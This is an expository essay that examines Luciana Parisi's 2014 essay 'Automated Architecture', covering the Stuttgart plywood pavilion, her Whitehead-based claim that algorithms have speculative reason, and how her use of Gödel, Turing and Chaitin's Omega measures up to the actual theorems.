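# Luciana Parisi's "Automated Architecture" and its theory of speculative reason in algorithms

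## The accelerationist reader and the design theory Parisi opposes

"Automated Architecture: Speculative Reason in the Age of the Algorithm" is a 2014 essay in which the philosopher and cultural theorist Luciana Parisi argues that automated computation has its own mode of reasoning. On her account, this reasoning neither deduces results from fixed rules nor copies the behaviour of physical matter.

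*Automated Architecture* uses architecture as its case. It opens by observing that over forty years computers in design went from running single machines for single tasks to a much more general role, which includes live simulations and models that a designer can adjust while they run. The essay discusses whole movements in design but doesn't analyze any particular building in detail, so readers who want to judge its argument have to find their own example.

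Parisi was then a senior lecturer at the Centre for Cultural Studies at Goldsmiths, University of London, where she ran a master's programme in interactive media, according to the contributor note reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. She received her doctorate from the University of Warwick in 1999. Duke University's profile *Luciana Parisi* also lists her as a member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective around Warwick that wrote about machines and markets in the 1990s, mixing philosophy, science fiction and rave culture. Her first book, *Abstract Sex* (2004), dealt with biotechnology and evolution. Her work on digital architecture came later. The bibliography in Monoskop's *Luciana Parisi* lists a paper called "Symbiotic Architecture" from 2009 and one on digital design and control from 2012.

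The book that followed, Parisi's *Contagious Architecture* (2013), already contains the essay's main thesis, that algorithmic computation is a mode of thought in its own right and more than a mathematical tool. Like the essay, it draws on the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician and metaphysician, who offers a vocabulary for kinds of thought that do not depend wholly on human beings. Both also draw on the idea of the incomputable, meaning a number or problem for which no algorithm can give every correct answer. The essay's subtitle echoes the title of the book's opening chapter, "Incomputable objects in the age of the algorithm". The essay is much shorter, at 24 pages to the book's 392, and uses this thesis to criticize one school of design and to develop an argument about capitalism.

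### The reader

That argument belongs to *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* (2014), the volume in which the essay first appeared. Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian edited it for two small presses, Urbanomic in Falmouth and Merve in Berlin.

Accelerationism is the view that the way beyond capitalism is to push its transforming tendencies further rather than resist them. Through these tendencies, markets and machines uproot inherited customs and turn particular things into abstract, exchangeable ones. Cunningham, in *A Marxist Heresy*, traces the name to Benjamin Noys's *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where Noys attacked the position; parts of the left then adopted the word for themselves. Left accelerationism, which Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out in a 2013 manifesto, wants to redirect technology built under capitalism towards a postcapitalist society. Mackay and Avanessian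 admit in their *Introduction* that the general position risks hoping for things to get worse, or cheering on the market while calling it radicalism. They think both are caricatures of what the volume contains.

The reader traces the idea's history in four parts. "Anticipations" includes Karl Marx on machinery and Samuel Butler on machine evolution, along with texts by Nikolai Fedorov and Thorstein Veblen. "Ferment" consists mostly of work by French thinkers after the revolt of May 1968, among them Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked whether the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. "Cyberculture" collects British writing of the 1990s, including two texts by the CCRU, Parisi's former collective. The last part, "Acceleration", contains responses to the 2013 manifesto and other new work, including Parisi's essay.

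Parisi's essay is in the last part of the book, on pages 401 to 424. It follows Tiziana Terranova's *Red Stack Attack!*, on algorithms and capital, and precedes Reza Negarestani's *The Labor of the Inhuman*, on reason and the revision of what being human means. The placement makes sense, since Parisi writes about algorithms and claims to find reason in them. The editors also explain why a book about capitalism includes an essay on design. They see the architectural software Parisi discusses as a sign of a wider growth in computers' power to search and evaluate, which "big data" systems also show.

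### Deduction, induction and the designer's curve

The essay relies heavily on the terms algorithm, axiom, deduction and induction. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions, such as the steps of long division, that a person or machine can follow without using judgement. An axiom is a statement that a system assumes without proof, such as Euclid's postulate that a straight line can join any two points. Deduction goes from general statements to what must follow from them, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule, which the next case may always contradict. If ten plywood strips snap at about the same curvature, there is good reason to expect the eleventh to do so too, but no proof that it will.

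Parisi lays the recent history of digital design over this pair. In the older practice, she writes, general rules come first and inform matter, and the computer works out the consequences. In the newer one, complex structures emerge from the local behaviour of materials, and the designer's reasoning becomes inductive. Her example of the older practice is the NURBS curve (non-uniform rational B-spline), the standard way in which design software stores a smooth line or surface. In simplified notation the curve is

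C(u) = Σ Nᵢ(u) wᵢ Pᵢ / Σ Nᵢ(u) wᵢ

The Pᵢ are control points, which the designer places and drags. Each weight wᵢ sets how strongly its point pulls on the curve, and the functions Nᵢ(u), which are piecewise polynomials, set how far along the curve that pull extends. As u runs from 0 to 1, the formula traces the curve. Every position on it can be calculated from the points, weights and functions.

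The formula has no term for thickness, stiffness or weight, so the software draws the same shape whether the designer plans to use steel or cardboard. An engineer finds out afterwards whether anyone can build it.

Wood adds a constraint that the formula lacks. According to textbook beam theory, bending a strip of thickness t to a radius R stretches its outer face by a fraction of roughly t/2R. For plywood 6.5 millimetres thick and a radius of one metre, that is about a third of one per cent. Halving the radius doubles the stretch, and at some point the sheet breaks, though only tests on the actual sheet can show where. A designer who starts from that limit chooses among shapes the wood can take, instead of drawing a shape from control points and perhaps having to give it up.

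### The case for material computation

Computational design thinking is the approach to architecture in which designers use computational processes to generate form, instead of drawing the form first and computing it afterwards. Material computation is the branch of it in which the physical behaviour of materials drives this process. Parisi takes her picture of both largely from *Computational Design Thinking* (2011), a collection edited by the architects Achim Menges and Sean Ahlquist. They describe a "profound shift" from computer-aided design to computational design, in which simulation replaces representation and designers generate integrated systems rather than make single objects. They still call the processes "designer-authored", whereas Parisi describes the school as handing the initiative to matter.

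In *Integral Computational Design*, Menges (2010) argues that ordinary computer-aided design uses the computer to model a particular shape, whereas computational design can use a material's complex behaviour as a design tool.

The best argument for the approach starts from a fault in normal practice. Fleischmann, Knippers and colleagues (2012), in *Material behaviour*, point out that in the physical world a thing's form is always connected to the forces on it, yet digital design treats the two in separate stages, with geometry first and engineering simulation second. An architect who settles the shape before knowing the forces can use the engineer's findings only to patch it, usually by adding material. If the program includes the material's behaviour from the start, form and structural performance can develop together, and the elements of the model bend or resist by known amounts instead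 of being inert outlines. Fleischmann and colleagues also claim that such a search can find workable structures outside the standard building types, where a designer would have had no reason to look.

A second method comes from biology. Menges and Ahlquist reprint D'Arcy Thompson, the zoologist who explained the shapes of organisms by physical forces, and John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm begins with a population of candidate designs, scores each for fitness (stiffness per kilogram, say), copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. Someone has to define the fitness score, but no one needs to know in advance what a good design looks like. Parisi fairly describes this method as one in which algorithms set the range of possibilities and measures of fitness rank the instances within it. A note in her essay, drawing on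 page 24 of the collection, adds that "agents", simple units with a few properties each, produce the overall form by interacting under the rules of an environment.

The collection is more varied than the school Parisi opposes. It includes work by Kostas Terzidis, a theorist of algorithmic design whom she quotes as an ally because he treats algorithms as abstract patterns that need not be tied to perception. She mainly opposes the material wing, which has produced actual buildings.

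### A pavilion of bent plywood

In 2010 two institutes at the University of Stuttgart, one headed by Menges and the other by the engineer Jan Knippers, built a temporary pavilion on campus that looked like a large woven basket. It was a bending-active structure. *Bending-active structures* (2011) defines these as structures that take their curved geometry from the elastic bending of parts that start out straight or flat. Builders normally try to limit bending, but the pavilion relied on it for its structure.

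The students and researchers began by testing the wood. Manuel Vollrath, one of the student designers, told Kaltenbach in *Teaching by Doing* that the team built test rigs to find out how tightly the plywood would bend and what stresses resulted. The University of Stuttgart's *ICD/ITKE Research Pavilion 2010* (2010) describes many experiments that measured how far thin strips deflected. The team turned these measurements into parametric rules, which are formulas in which changing one quantity changes all those that depend on it.

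Next they looked for a geometry that would use the bending and also make a decent piece of architecture. They settled on a ring of paired arches. In each pair, a bent section of one strip lies beside a section of its neighbour that is in tension and holds the bend in place. The two roles alternate along the strips. The energy stored in the bends stiffens the whole structure. The full ring has forty pairs, or eighty strips.

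Bending forces would have concentrated at certain points if the joints between strips had not shifted position along the structure, so the program varied their locations. This produced 80 different strip patterns and more than 500 parts, each with a different geometry, which would have been impractical to draw by hand. A single process of about 6,400 lines of code worked out the geometry and produced the data for both the structural analysis and the six-axis robot that cut the flat pieces. The finished shell was a ring of birch plywood only 6.5 millimetres thick. The university gives its diameter as more than twelve metres, while Kaltenbach gives it as ten.

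A separate simulation checked the structure by the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves for the forces on each. It had to start with the eighty strips lying flat, bend them, couple them, and then add wind and snow. Kaltenbach reports that the design program ran in a few minutes, while the simulation took a day and a half on an efficient computer.

This difference gives some meaning to the slogan "Material has the ability to compute," which opens Fleischmann and Menges's *ICD/ITKE Research Pavilion* (2011). They mean that a material construct is the equilibrium of a network of forces and constraints. When the builders couple the real strips, the wood settles into equilibrium without any calculation, while the computer needs a day and a half to approximate the same state. Taken literally, the slogan is too broad, since a sagging bookshelf also reaches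 an equilibrium and few people would say that it computes. It is sensible as advice to designers, who can let the material reach its own equilibrium and then measure the result.

*Computational Design Synthesis Embedding Material Behaviour in Generative Computational Processes* (Fleischmann, Lienhard and Menges, 2011) compares the team's digital models with a scan of the built pavilion. The university concludes that the method is "a feasible proposition", which is a modest claim, and its account gives no figure for the remaining error. The researchers also recorded how the plywood lost tension as it aged, as data for later models. They drew a rule from tests, checked it against a building and collected new data to correct it. This is induction in the ordinary scientific sense, and it supports Parisi's description of the school.

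Her description fits other parts of the job less well. Neither the university nor Kaltenbach reports any breeding of candidate designs or automatic ranking by fitness. People chose the ring of paired arches, partly for its appearance and function. The induction took place at the test rig, and the computer then deduced results from the measurements using rules its programmers had given it, much as it does with a NURBS curve. Parisi objects that material computation credits matter with the work and leaves the algorithm's part unexplained. In the Stuttgart pavilion, that part was 6,400 lines of code that turned a table of deflections into 500 different pieces of wood.

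## Parisi's argument that algorithms have a reason of their own

Parisi's argument starts from code of this kind, although she never mentions the pavilion. Her essay has an untitled opening against material computation, followed by parts called "Randomness" and "Speculative Reason". The argument runs through all three in four steps. She gives no worked example, so the one used here is invented.

Suppose an architect has to divide a timber-framed flat, ten metres by six, into five rooms. The architect writes a program that places walls at random, throws away any plan with a room below a minimum area, and scores the rest for daylight and short corridors. The program makes ten thousand plans overnight and displays the twenty highest-scoring ones in the morning.

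### 1. Material computation credits matter with the algorithm's work

In the opening part, Parisi grants that the material school no longer imposes general rules on matter from above. But she thinks it has only moved the source of reason from ideal forms or a thinking subject to physical causes, so the computer still passes on an order that comes from somewhere else.

She calls this "idealist materialism", a label that makes sense if the matter in question is already an idealization. Otherwise it would seem contradictory, since idealists take ideas to be fundamental and materialists take matter to be. A program that works with wood receives only numbers, which somebody got from the wood by deciding what to measure and how finely, and the school then talks as if the numbers were the wood. Parisi objects that this way of talking "risks disqualifying rather than explaining" the process that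 extracts physical variables and makes them abstract.

In the illustration, the architect also gives the program a table of how far timber beams of various depths can span. The table rules out some plans, such as one with a very wide living room and no post. It doesn't help decide whether the bedroom should open off the kitchen, and it doesn't rank the plans. Saying that the timber generated the plan would therefore leave out most of what the program did overnight.

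This is convincing as a point about explanation, but it doesn't yet show that the algorithm has a reason of its own. The credit could go to the architect, who wrote the program and chose the scores. Menges and Ahlquist credit the designer in this way with their phrase "designer-authored". Parisi therefore has to show that something happens in the program that neither the material nor the architect put there.

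### 2. Algorithms form a "second nature"

Parisi next claims that algorithms select and abstract from the data they receive, producing new data for later operations to work on. As automation accelerates, this new data builds up into what she calls a "second nature", an algorithmic evolution with physical and conceptual levels of order that are "not one with matter".

"Automated Architecture" does little to explain the claim that algorithms have a reason of their own. Parisi restates the argument for a different collection in *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015), which offers a better example, high-frequency share trading. Trading programs decide in milliseconds, while a person needs about a second to recognize a danger and react to it (p. 126). The programs respond mostly to the output of other programs. Their interactions produce events with their own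 regularities, which people have to study from outside, much as they study the weather.

Parisi draws on Kostas Terzidis, who distinguishes making algorithms from computerization and digitization, which transfer existing things into a computer. In his view, extracting an algorithm is a high-level abstraction, and the resulting patterns need not be tied to perception, so designers can use them to explore beyond what they could picture. Parisi goes further and says that these patterns have an intelligibility of their own, which matches neither rational knowledge nor intuition. She also borrows the terms "manifest image" and "scientific image", which go back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. The manifest image is what the user sees on the screen, and it differs from what the algorithm does.

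The flat shows how much of this is plainly true. The architect sees coloured rooms, while the program handles lists of coordinates and compares scores. The ten thousand plans are also related in ways that don't exist in any building or its materials but are real enough for anyone to check. For example, two plans that differ by a single door are close neighbours in the program, even if changing one into the other on site would mean taking down a loadbearing wall.

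However, a multiplication table's order doesn't come from planks either, and nobody credits the table with reasoning. Terzidis doesn't show that algorithms reason, because in the passage Parisi quotes he treats algorithmic processes as a vehicle for exploration, which leaves the exploring to whoever uses them. Parisi herself objects when the material school reduces computation to "a mere vehicle" for displaying what matter does. So she needs stronger support for her argument, and she looks for it in mathematics.

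### 3. Randomness inside computation becomes new axioms

In "Randomness", Parisi uses the incomputable to argue that an algorithm's outputs do not all simply follow from its rules. If they did, the second nature would be a long deduction and its author could claim all of it. Parisi starts from Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's proofs that no finite set of rules settles every mathematical question, and from Gregory Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips will eventually halt. Omega has a definite value, but its digits are algorithmically random, meaning no program much shorter than the sequence can produce them.

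Parisi concludes from this that some randomness originates within algorithms, whereas people tend to assume that programs are orderly and that disorder enters through sensors and users. Her 2015 restatement contrasts the contingency that interactive systems take in from their environment with the randomness that interests her, which works within the algorithmic procedure (pp. 129–133). In *Technics and Contingency*, a comparison of two other theorists of computation, Díaz Alva (2024) calls the view that contingency lies only outside computational technologies the "externality thesis" and the view that some of it lies within them the "internality thesis." Parisi clearly holds the internality thesis.

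She then adds that computation continues through this randomness by making it discrete, turning patternless data into definite values and rules that later operations can use. Such a rule works as an axiom because the system reasons from it without having proved it. Parisi takes the view that mathematics is an open system, in which people keep changing axioms and rules as they build theories, and applies it to computers working without a mathematician. She concludes that computation "can only discover and revise truths through a continuous production of axioms". This "experimental axiomatic" is computation that produces and revises its own axioms while it runs.

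A second version of the floor-plan program gives an idea of what she means. After every thousand plans, it finds any feature that the best fifty share and makes it compulsory for the next thousand. If the bathroom adjoins the kitchen in all fifty, every flat the program makes from then on will have that layout. The architect didn't write that rule, and nobody could have derived it from the table of beams. It arose partly by accident, but it governs every plan until a later batch replaces it.

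The program revises its own axioms, which makes it more interesting than a fixed calculation. But the architect wrote the instruction that turns shared features into rules, and the program can't change that instruction. Its accidents also come from an ordinary random number generator, whereas Parisi's claim is about incomputability, a much stronger property. Her conclusion depends on whether the mathematics of Omega describes something that happens in running software.

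### 4. The new axioms call for speculative reason

Deduction can't supply an axiom that doesn't follow from existing ones. Induction, as Parisi describes it, derives its truths from what already happens in the physical world. In the essay's last part, she therefore calls for a mode of reason that goes beyond both but still makes use of truth and fact. She finds it in Whitehead's *The Function of Reason* (1929), a book of lectures in which he defines reason as "the self-discipline of the originative element in history".

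On Parisi's reading, Whitehead warns against two accounts of reason. The first, pure reason, treats the universe as a mere example of a theoretical system, which Parisi compares to the belief that one short, elegant formula could produce all the complexity in the world. The second, practical reason, is just one factor among others in the world, a method for getting something done. Its counterpart in software is the interactive model, in which the program is one component of a system driven by physical inputs. Speculative reason fits neither account. It serves only its own interest, making abstract schemes and then going beyond them.

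Reason also works by final causes. An efficient cause brings an event about, and a final cause is the purpose for which it happens. Whitehead's example is his own lecture, which he is writing with the intention of delivering it at Princeton. Without final causes, he says, the word "intention" has no meaning (p. 13). Parisi argues that concepts add something to the facts a process inherits, instead of merely reflecting their material causes. She denies that this commits her to a fixed goal towards which everything tends. The purpose of reason is to revise its own premises, so it is "progressive and never final".

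Parisi explains algorithms' own reason through Whitehead's concept of conceptual prehension. "Prehension" is his word for the way one event takes up something else into itself, with or without awareness. A physical prehension takes up an actual thing, while a conceptual prehension takes up a possibility in the form of a valuation. In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead gives the example of thirst in a burning desert, where the body's physical tendency is to get drier but there is also an appetite for water (p. 89). The water can guide what the traveller does even though it is absent. Parisi thinks algorithms have something comparable, since they select and evaluate data and add patterns that the data did not contain.

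A third version of the floor-plan program, one that changes its own criterion, would illustrate this. It starts by rewarding short corridors. After some nights it begins to reward the number of different routes through the flat instead, though no one asked for that and no instruction specified when to switch. If this happened, it would be natural to say that the program had taken up a possibility, valued it and let it direct the work. This behaviour would justify Parisi's conclusion, but it is much harder to produce than the behaviour of the second version.

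### How well the reading fits Whitehead

Whitehead's book begins with two views of reason, which he wants to combine. He names them after Plato, who seeks complete understanding, and Ulysses, who seeks an immediate method of action (pp. 9–11). Speculative reason belongs to Plato, and this is a problem for Parisi because Whitehead describes it as disinterested curiosity, with faith that every particular fact illustrates general principles (pp. 37–38). That is very close to the "pure" reason she says he rejects. Her quotation about reason being its own dominant interest comes from the same passage, where Whitehead uses it to distinguish Plato's reason from Ulysses's, not to introduce a third kind.

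Parisi could have made a better case from *Process and Reality*. Whitehead complains there that philosophers adopted deduction from mathematics as their standard method (p. 10), and that induction as Francis Bacon conceived it would have left science where it found it (p. 5). He compares real discovery to the flight of an aeroplane, which takes off from particular observations, flies through "the thin air of imaginative generalization", and lands to observe again. The middle of that flight is neither deduction nor induction, so Whitehead does offer something of the sort Parisi wants. The words "progressive and never final" come from the same chapter (p. 9), where they describe rationalism, the long effort to clarify thought by building schemes of ideas and correcting them.

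But Parisi says little about how speculation should be tested against fact. For Whitehead, fact has authority over thought, and speculation proves itself above all by leading to a practical technique that works. He calls this interplay between thought and practice "the test by which the charlatanism of speculation is restrained" (pp. 80–81). In Parisi's account, axioms give way to other axioms as the computation goes on, but she doesn't explain what would show that one was mistaken. The rule that put every bathroom beside the kitchen, for example, might be a bad one. To find out, someone would have to ask a plumber or a tenant, or at least test the rule against a measure that the program had not produced.

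Parisi also uses final causes more loosely than Whitehead does. She says that reason counteracts the causal chain and that final and efficient causes are entangled asymmetrically. Whitehead does speak of a "counter-agency", but to explain how a universe that is running down could have come to exist (pp. 25–28). He insists that neither kind of cause should arbitrarily limit the other, and that efficient causes do determine whatever they can determine. This is awkward for a theory of software, because once the code, the inputs and the random numbers are in place, efficient causes seem to determine every floor plan.

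Parisi calls speculative reason "a machine of emphasis upon novelty", where Whitehead's word was "organ" (p. 20). The substitution passes over whether Whitehead would have granted reason to a machine at all, a question that his text makes quite hard. Some of what he writes supports her. He holds that consciousness is not a necessary part of mental experience (p. 32). He also holds that every "occasion of experience", his term for the momentary events that make up reality, has a mental side as well as a physical one, and that the faintest kind of mentality pervades all nature (pp. 32–33). He therefore couldn't deny reason to a computer merely because it is unconscious or made of metal.

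The rest of the chapter suggests the opposite. Whitehead says that this faintest mentality is "slavish conformity" and amounts to one more factor in efficient causation (pp. 33–34). Reason appears only where there are appetites and something criticizes them, which is why he calls it "the appetition of appetitions" (p. 33). Speculative reason is rarer still. In the later chapters, Whitehead says that it has a history of about six thousand years (p. 40) and that its restlessness distinguishes men from the animals (p. 65). The closest he comes to discussing a machine is the battleship *Utah*, on a voyage round South America with the President-elect. He finds it ridiculous to explain the voyage by physical laws alone, because that leaves out the purposes of the shipbuilders and the politician (pp. 13–14), but he doesn't consider whether the ship has a purpose of its own.

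The first two versions of the floor-plan program are in the same position as the ship. The third at least has the right structure, since part of it evaluates the program's own standards of evaluation, but it may have no appetites that could be evaluated. Whitehead calls mentality "emotional purpose" (p. 32), and there is no obvious reason to think that a score favoring short corridors is a want. His metaphysics allows for a machine that did want things and could criticize its wants, but it gives no support to the idea that algorithms already reason because they select and rank.

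Hansen (2025), in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself*, disputes the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's account of computation as self-determining, arguing that for Whitehead all prehension has both a physical and a conceptual side. The objection has less force against Parisi, who says that automated systems process the incomputable physically as well as conceptually. But she treats the conceptual side as more important and offers less evidence for it.

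The 2014 essay gives algorithms "an experimental final cause or purpose", but in the 2015 restatement Parisi describes the second nature as a "purposeless" intelligence (p. 136) and contrasts it with reason that aims at an end (p. 130). The two descriptions may be compatible if "purposeless" means only that no end is fixed in advance, and Parisi still describes algorithms in the later text as expressing ends unlike those of organic thought (p. 136). But the later text no longer lists Whitehead in its references, presumably because he holds that reason is inexplicable if purpose has no effect (p. 27).

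### What Parisi finally claims

Parisi is more cautious in the last paragraph of the 2014 essay than in the pages before it. In those pages she writes as if it were settled that automation has led to the discovery of an intelligible function in computation, and that randomness has turned mechanical routines into the production of new axioms. In the last paragraph she asks "whether automated algorithms are able to redirect their own final reason" as they process infinite amounts of data. She answers only that the possibility of a design thinking that belongs to the algorithm's own reason is "hard to dismiss", whether or not anyone can prove it.

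That is the right question, and it separates the third floor-plan program from the second. Her answer is weak, however. Many possibilities are hard to dismiss, and this one is harder than most because she hasn't said what a program would have to do, or fail to do, for the answer to be no. The 2015 text doesn't get further. Parisi calls her thoughts there "still in an early phase" (p. 130), and near the end she again finds it hard to dismiss the possibility that automated thought has gone beyond representation (p. 136).

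## What incomputability proves about running programs

Parisi needs incomputability to show that a program's rules do not determine everything that happens inside it. The theorems she relies on are exact enough to compare with her claims sentence by sentence. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so what follows rests on the theorems themselves.

### Gödel and Turing

The mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a finite set of axioms from which people could derive every mathematical truth mechanically. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible even for whole numbers. For any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor refute. A stronger system of the same kind may prove that statement, but it will leave others undecided.

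Five years later Alan Turing asked whether an algorithm could take any program, together with its data, and correctly determine whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a tester existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code, loops forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will loop. The tester would be wrong about this program, so no tester can be right about every program.

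Parisi gets both results slightly wrong. She writes that no finite set of rules could predict whether a computation would halt "at a given moment", but anyone can find that out by running the program until that moment. No general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop, though this is often easy to answer in a particular case. The floor-plan program's loop counter, for example, shows that it stops after making ten thousand plans. She also takes Gödel to have shown that no rules can determine the state of things "before things had run their course". His theorem is about what follows from axioms and doesn't involve time.

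### Omega

Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, an article that Parisi quotes at length, builds Omega, the halting probability of a random program, from Turing's problem. A coin flip supplies each bit of the program for as long as the computer asks for more. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts

where |p| is the program's length in bits. A program that halts has stopped asking for bits, so no halting program is the beginning of another. This keeps the total from going above 1.

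Suppose that on a toy machine the programs 0, 10 and 111 halt and no others do. Then Omega is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 7/8. An observer who knows this total, but not which programs produce it, can run all the programs side by side until those that have halted add up to 7/8. At that point 110 is still running. If it ever halted, it would add another 1/8 and bring the total to 1, which is more than Omega, so the observer knows it never will.

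The toy machine's Omega is an ordinary fraction, but Omega is incomputable when the machine is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other. Omega can still be approximated from below by running, at each stage K, every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adding up the contributions of those that have halted. The total never falls, and it eventually gets as close to Omega as anyone likes, but nobody can tell how close it is. If 0 and 10 halt within a second on the toy machine and 111 takes a million years, the total stays at 3/4 all that time and looks finished.

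Chaitin also proves that no program much shorter than N bits can print the first N bits of Omega. The proof extends the reasoning about 110. Anyone who has those N bits can run programs until the total matches them. Any program of up to N bits that is still running will then run forever, because halting would push the total too high. If a much shorter program could print the N bits, adding a few instructions would let it find every halting program of up to N bits, collect their outputs and print something not among them. But the extended program would also halt and have fewer than N bits, so its output would have to be among them.

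The same limit applies to theories. A computer can work through the consequences of a set of axioms and pick out theorems such as "the fortieth bit of Omega is 1". If the axioms determined many more bits of Omega than it takes to write the axioms down, they would compress Omega, which is impossible. A theory whose axioms take N bits to write down therefore determines at most N + c bits of Omega, where c is a constant. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, by Calude, Dinneen and Shu, reports that c is 15,328 for one machine that Chaitin described.

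Calude and colleagues did, however, find the first 64 of these bits for one universal machine. They ran every candidate program of up to 84 bits for at most 100 instructions, and proved that any program still running then would never stop. About 3.2 million programs halted. This gave only a lower bound, since longer programs might add enough to carry over and change earlier digits. They then proved that all the longer programs together add less than 2^(−68), which made the 64 bits certain. They call the method "essentially non-scalable" because it requires proofs that long programs loop, and no general method exists for proving this.

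Parisi says that formal deductive logic cannot reabsorb the incomputable. That is true of Omega as a whole, but these 64 bits of it came from running programs and proving theorems about those programs.

### Parisi's statements about Omega

Parisi correctly defines Omega as the limit of a computable, increasing sequence of rational numbers, in nearly the same words as the abstract by Calude and colleagues. But she also calls it "infinitely large", although it is a probability and lies between 0 and 1. Presumably she means that its digits go on forever, but that is also true of 1/3. Omega is unusual because no short program produces its digits.

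Parisi compounds the confusion by also using "incomputables" as another name for the "infinite quantities of data" in online systems. Infinite quantity doesn't make data incomputable. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but a one-line program can list them. The contents of a data centre are finite, and every finite string of bits is computable because some program contains the string and prints it. So nothing a computer holds in memory is incomputable in Turing's sense. A finite string can still be algorithmically random, though only as a matter of degree.

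She also refers to "incomputable algorithms", which is a contradiction in terms. Numbers and problems can be incomputable, but an algorithm is a way of computing. If she means algorithms whose results nobody can foresee without running them, many exist, but they still compute their results.

Parisi next claims that incomputable parts are in the majority and can take over the whole of programming. This resembles a real theorem. All possible programs would fit in a single numbered list and the real numbers would not, so almost all real numbers are incomputable. Something similar holds for finite strings: fewer than one in a thousand of any given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than themselves. But these results are about all possible numbers and strings, and a running program doesn't draw its contents from them at random, so they don't show that most of what it contains is incomputable.

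Finally, Parisi says that the acceleration of automation reveals that "inputs are as big as outputs". This is roughly true of a program that prints the bits of Omega, because the programmer has to supply nearly all of them. It is false of pi, Chaitin's own example of a number with little information, because a short program can print as many digits as anyone wants. It is also false of the floor-plan program. In her 2015 restatement, as Díaz Alva summarizes it, Parisi takes algorithmic randomness to mean that data tend to increase in volume between input and output, which is almost the opposite claim. The volume often does increase, but Chaitin's theory measures the length of the shortest program that would produce the data, not their volume.

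### What counts as an axiom

Chaitin uses the word "axiom" in its ordinary sense. Any theory settles only a limited number of Omega's bits, so people can get the rest only by assuming them. Chaitin concludes that mathematicians should be readier to adopt new axioms on good evidence, much as physicists adopt laws. Precedents include Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers eventually replaced to describe curved spaces. Even this modest conclusion is open to dispute, and Crowell (2006) notes in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that Chaitin's popular book admits this.

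In Parisi's experimental axiomatic, the program revises its own axioms, and "axiom" has come to mean a value the program has stored, a rule it follows, or a truth about something not yet known. Only the last of these can be true or false. For example, "every bathroom adjoins the kitchen" began as a feature of fifty good floor plans and became an instruction, which can be wise or foolish but not true. If storing a new value counts as revising an axiom, then even a kitchen timer revises its axioms, because it stores a new value every second.

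Omega provides a better example of a program discovering and revising truths than any Parisi gives. A program that approximates Omega from below can keep a guess for each bit and correct it as more programs halt. Calude and colleagues point out that the guess for the kth bit may switch between 0 and 1 at most about 2^k times. After the last switch, the guess stays correct, although no computation can confirm in general that the last switch has happened. This is very close to what Parisi describes, and the truths concern a number that really is incomputable. Yet the program's rules never change, and each guess follows from them by deduction.

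Recent proofs by machines also show that new truths can be found without new axioms. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. According to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the key to the proof is a newly constructed differential equation, and the proof has a formal version in Lean, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules. The models therefore invented something without changing the axioms. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of certain logical problems that hundreds of papers had used as a premise. Computer scientists now have to revise that premise, but the disproof also passed Lean's check under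 fixed axioms.

### Where patternless data come from

The main objection to Parisi follows from the definition of complexity that Calude and colleagues use. The complexity H(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a deterministic program turns some input into x, then the program and the input together already amount to a description of x. Therefore

H(x) ≤ |program| + |input| + c

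where the constant c depends on the machine and not on x. A deterministic program can expand, rearrange or lose information, but its output is never more complex than what went in, apart from that constant.

Suppose the floor-plan program takes up 40 kilobytes and its random number generator starts from a 64-bit seed. The ten thousand plans might fill several gigabytes and look thoroughly irregular, but anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce them all. If the architect replaces the generator with a device that measures electrical noise, the plans may contain a lot of real randomness, all of which will come from the device.

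Programs that run indefinitely gain a little more complexity, because describing their state at a particular step also requires the step number. But even a trillion takes only about forty bits to write, so a closed program gains very little complexity from running for a long time. Parisi's claim that patternless data are "generated within computation itself" therefore fails for any closed program.

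Omega, Chaitin's number, doesn't support the claim, because it sums up the behaviour of infinitely many programs and no single program produces it. Díaz Alva explains that Parisi prefers Chaitin to Turing because she thinks Chaitin moved the incomputable from the outer limit of computation to the inside of every procedure. But anyone who could compute all the bits of Omega could solve the halting problem, and the converse also holds, as Calude and colleagues note. Omega is therefore Turing's limit in compressed form, and is no more present inside any individual program than the halting problem is.

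### Interaction and chaos

A defender of Parisi could answer that the inequality describes an old-fashioned kind of computing, in which a program receives all its input at the start, runs and then halts. Servers and trading programs aren't supposed to halt. Their input keeps arriving, and part of it depends on their earlier output, so the inequality has no complete input to refer to at the start. Parisi's share-trading programs can create a price history this way that no programmer wrote or imagined. Parisi herself says that incomputables grow in interactive, parallel and online systems.

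This is a fair description of most modern software, and a good reason to think that a program's behaviour can go beyond what its author planned. But the inequality still holds over any finite period if all the input received in that period is counted. Two deterministic programs that exchange messages in a fixed order and in isolation amount to one larger deterministic program. Any substantial further complexity has to come from customers, news and accidents of network timing. The patternless data in this reply therefore come from outside the programs, so the reply gives up Parisi's internality thesis.

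Parisi also draws on Giuseppe Longo, who writes about incomputability in physics and biology. By her account, he explains that a few simple deterministic rules may produce chaotic behaviour, and that even closed, finite systems can be undecidable. So a system can be deterministic without being predictable. One example is a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Two starting values that differ only in the fifteenth decimal place will usually give unrelated results after about fifty steps.

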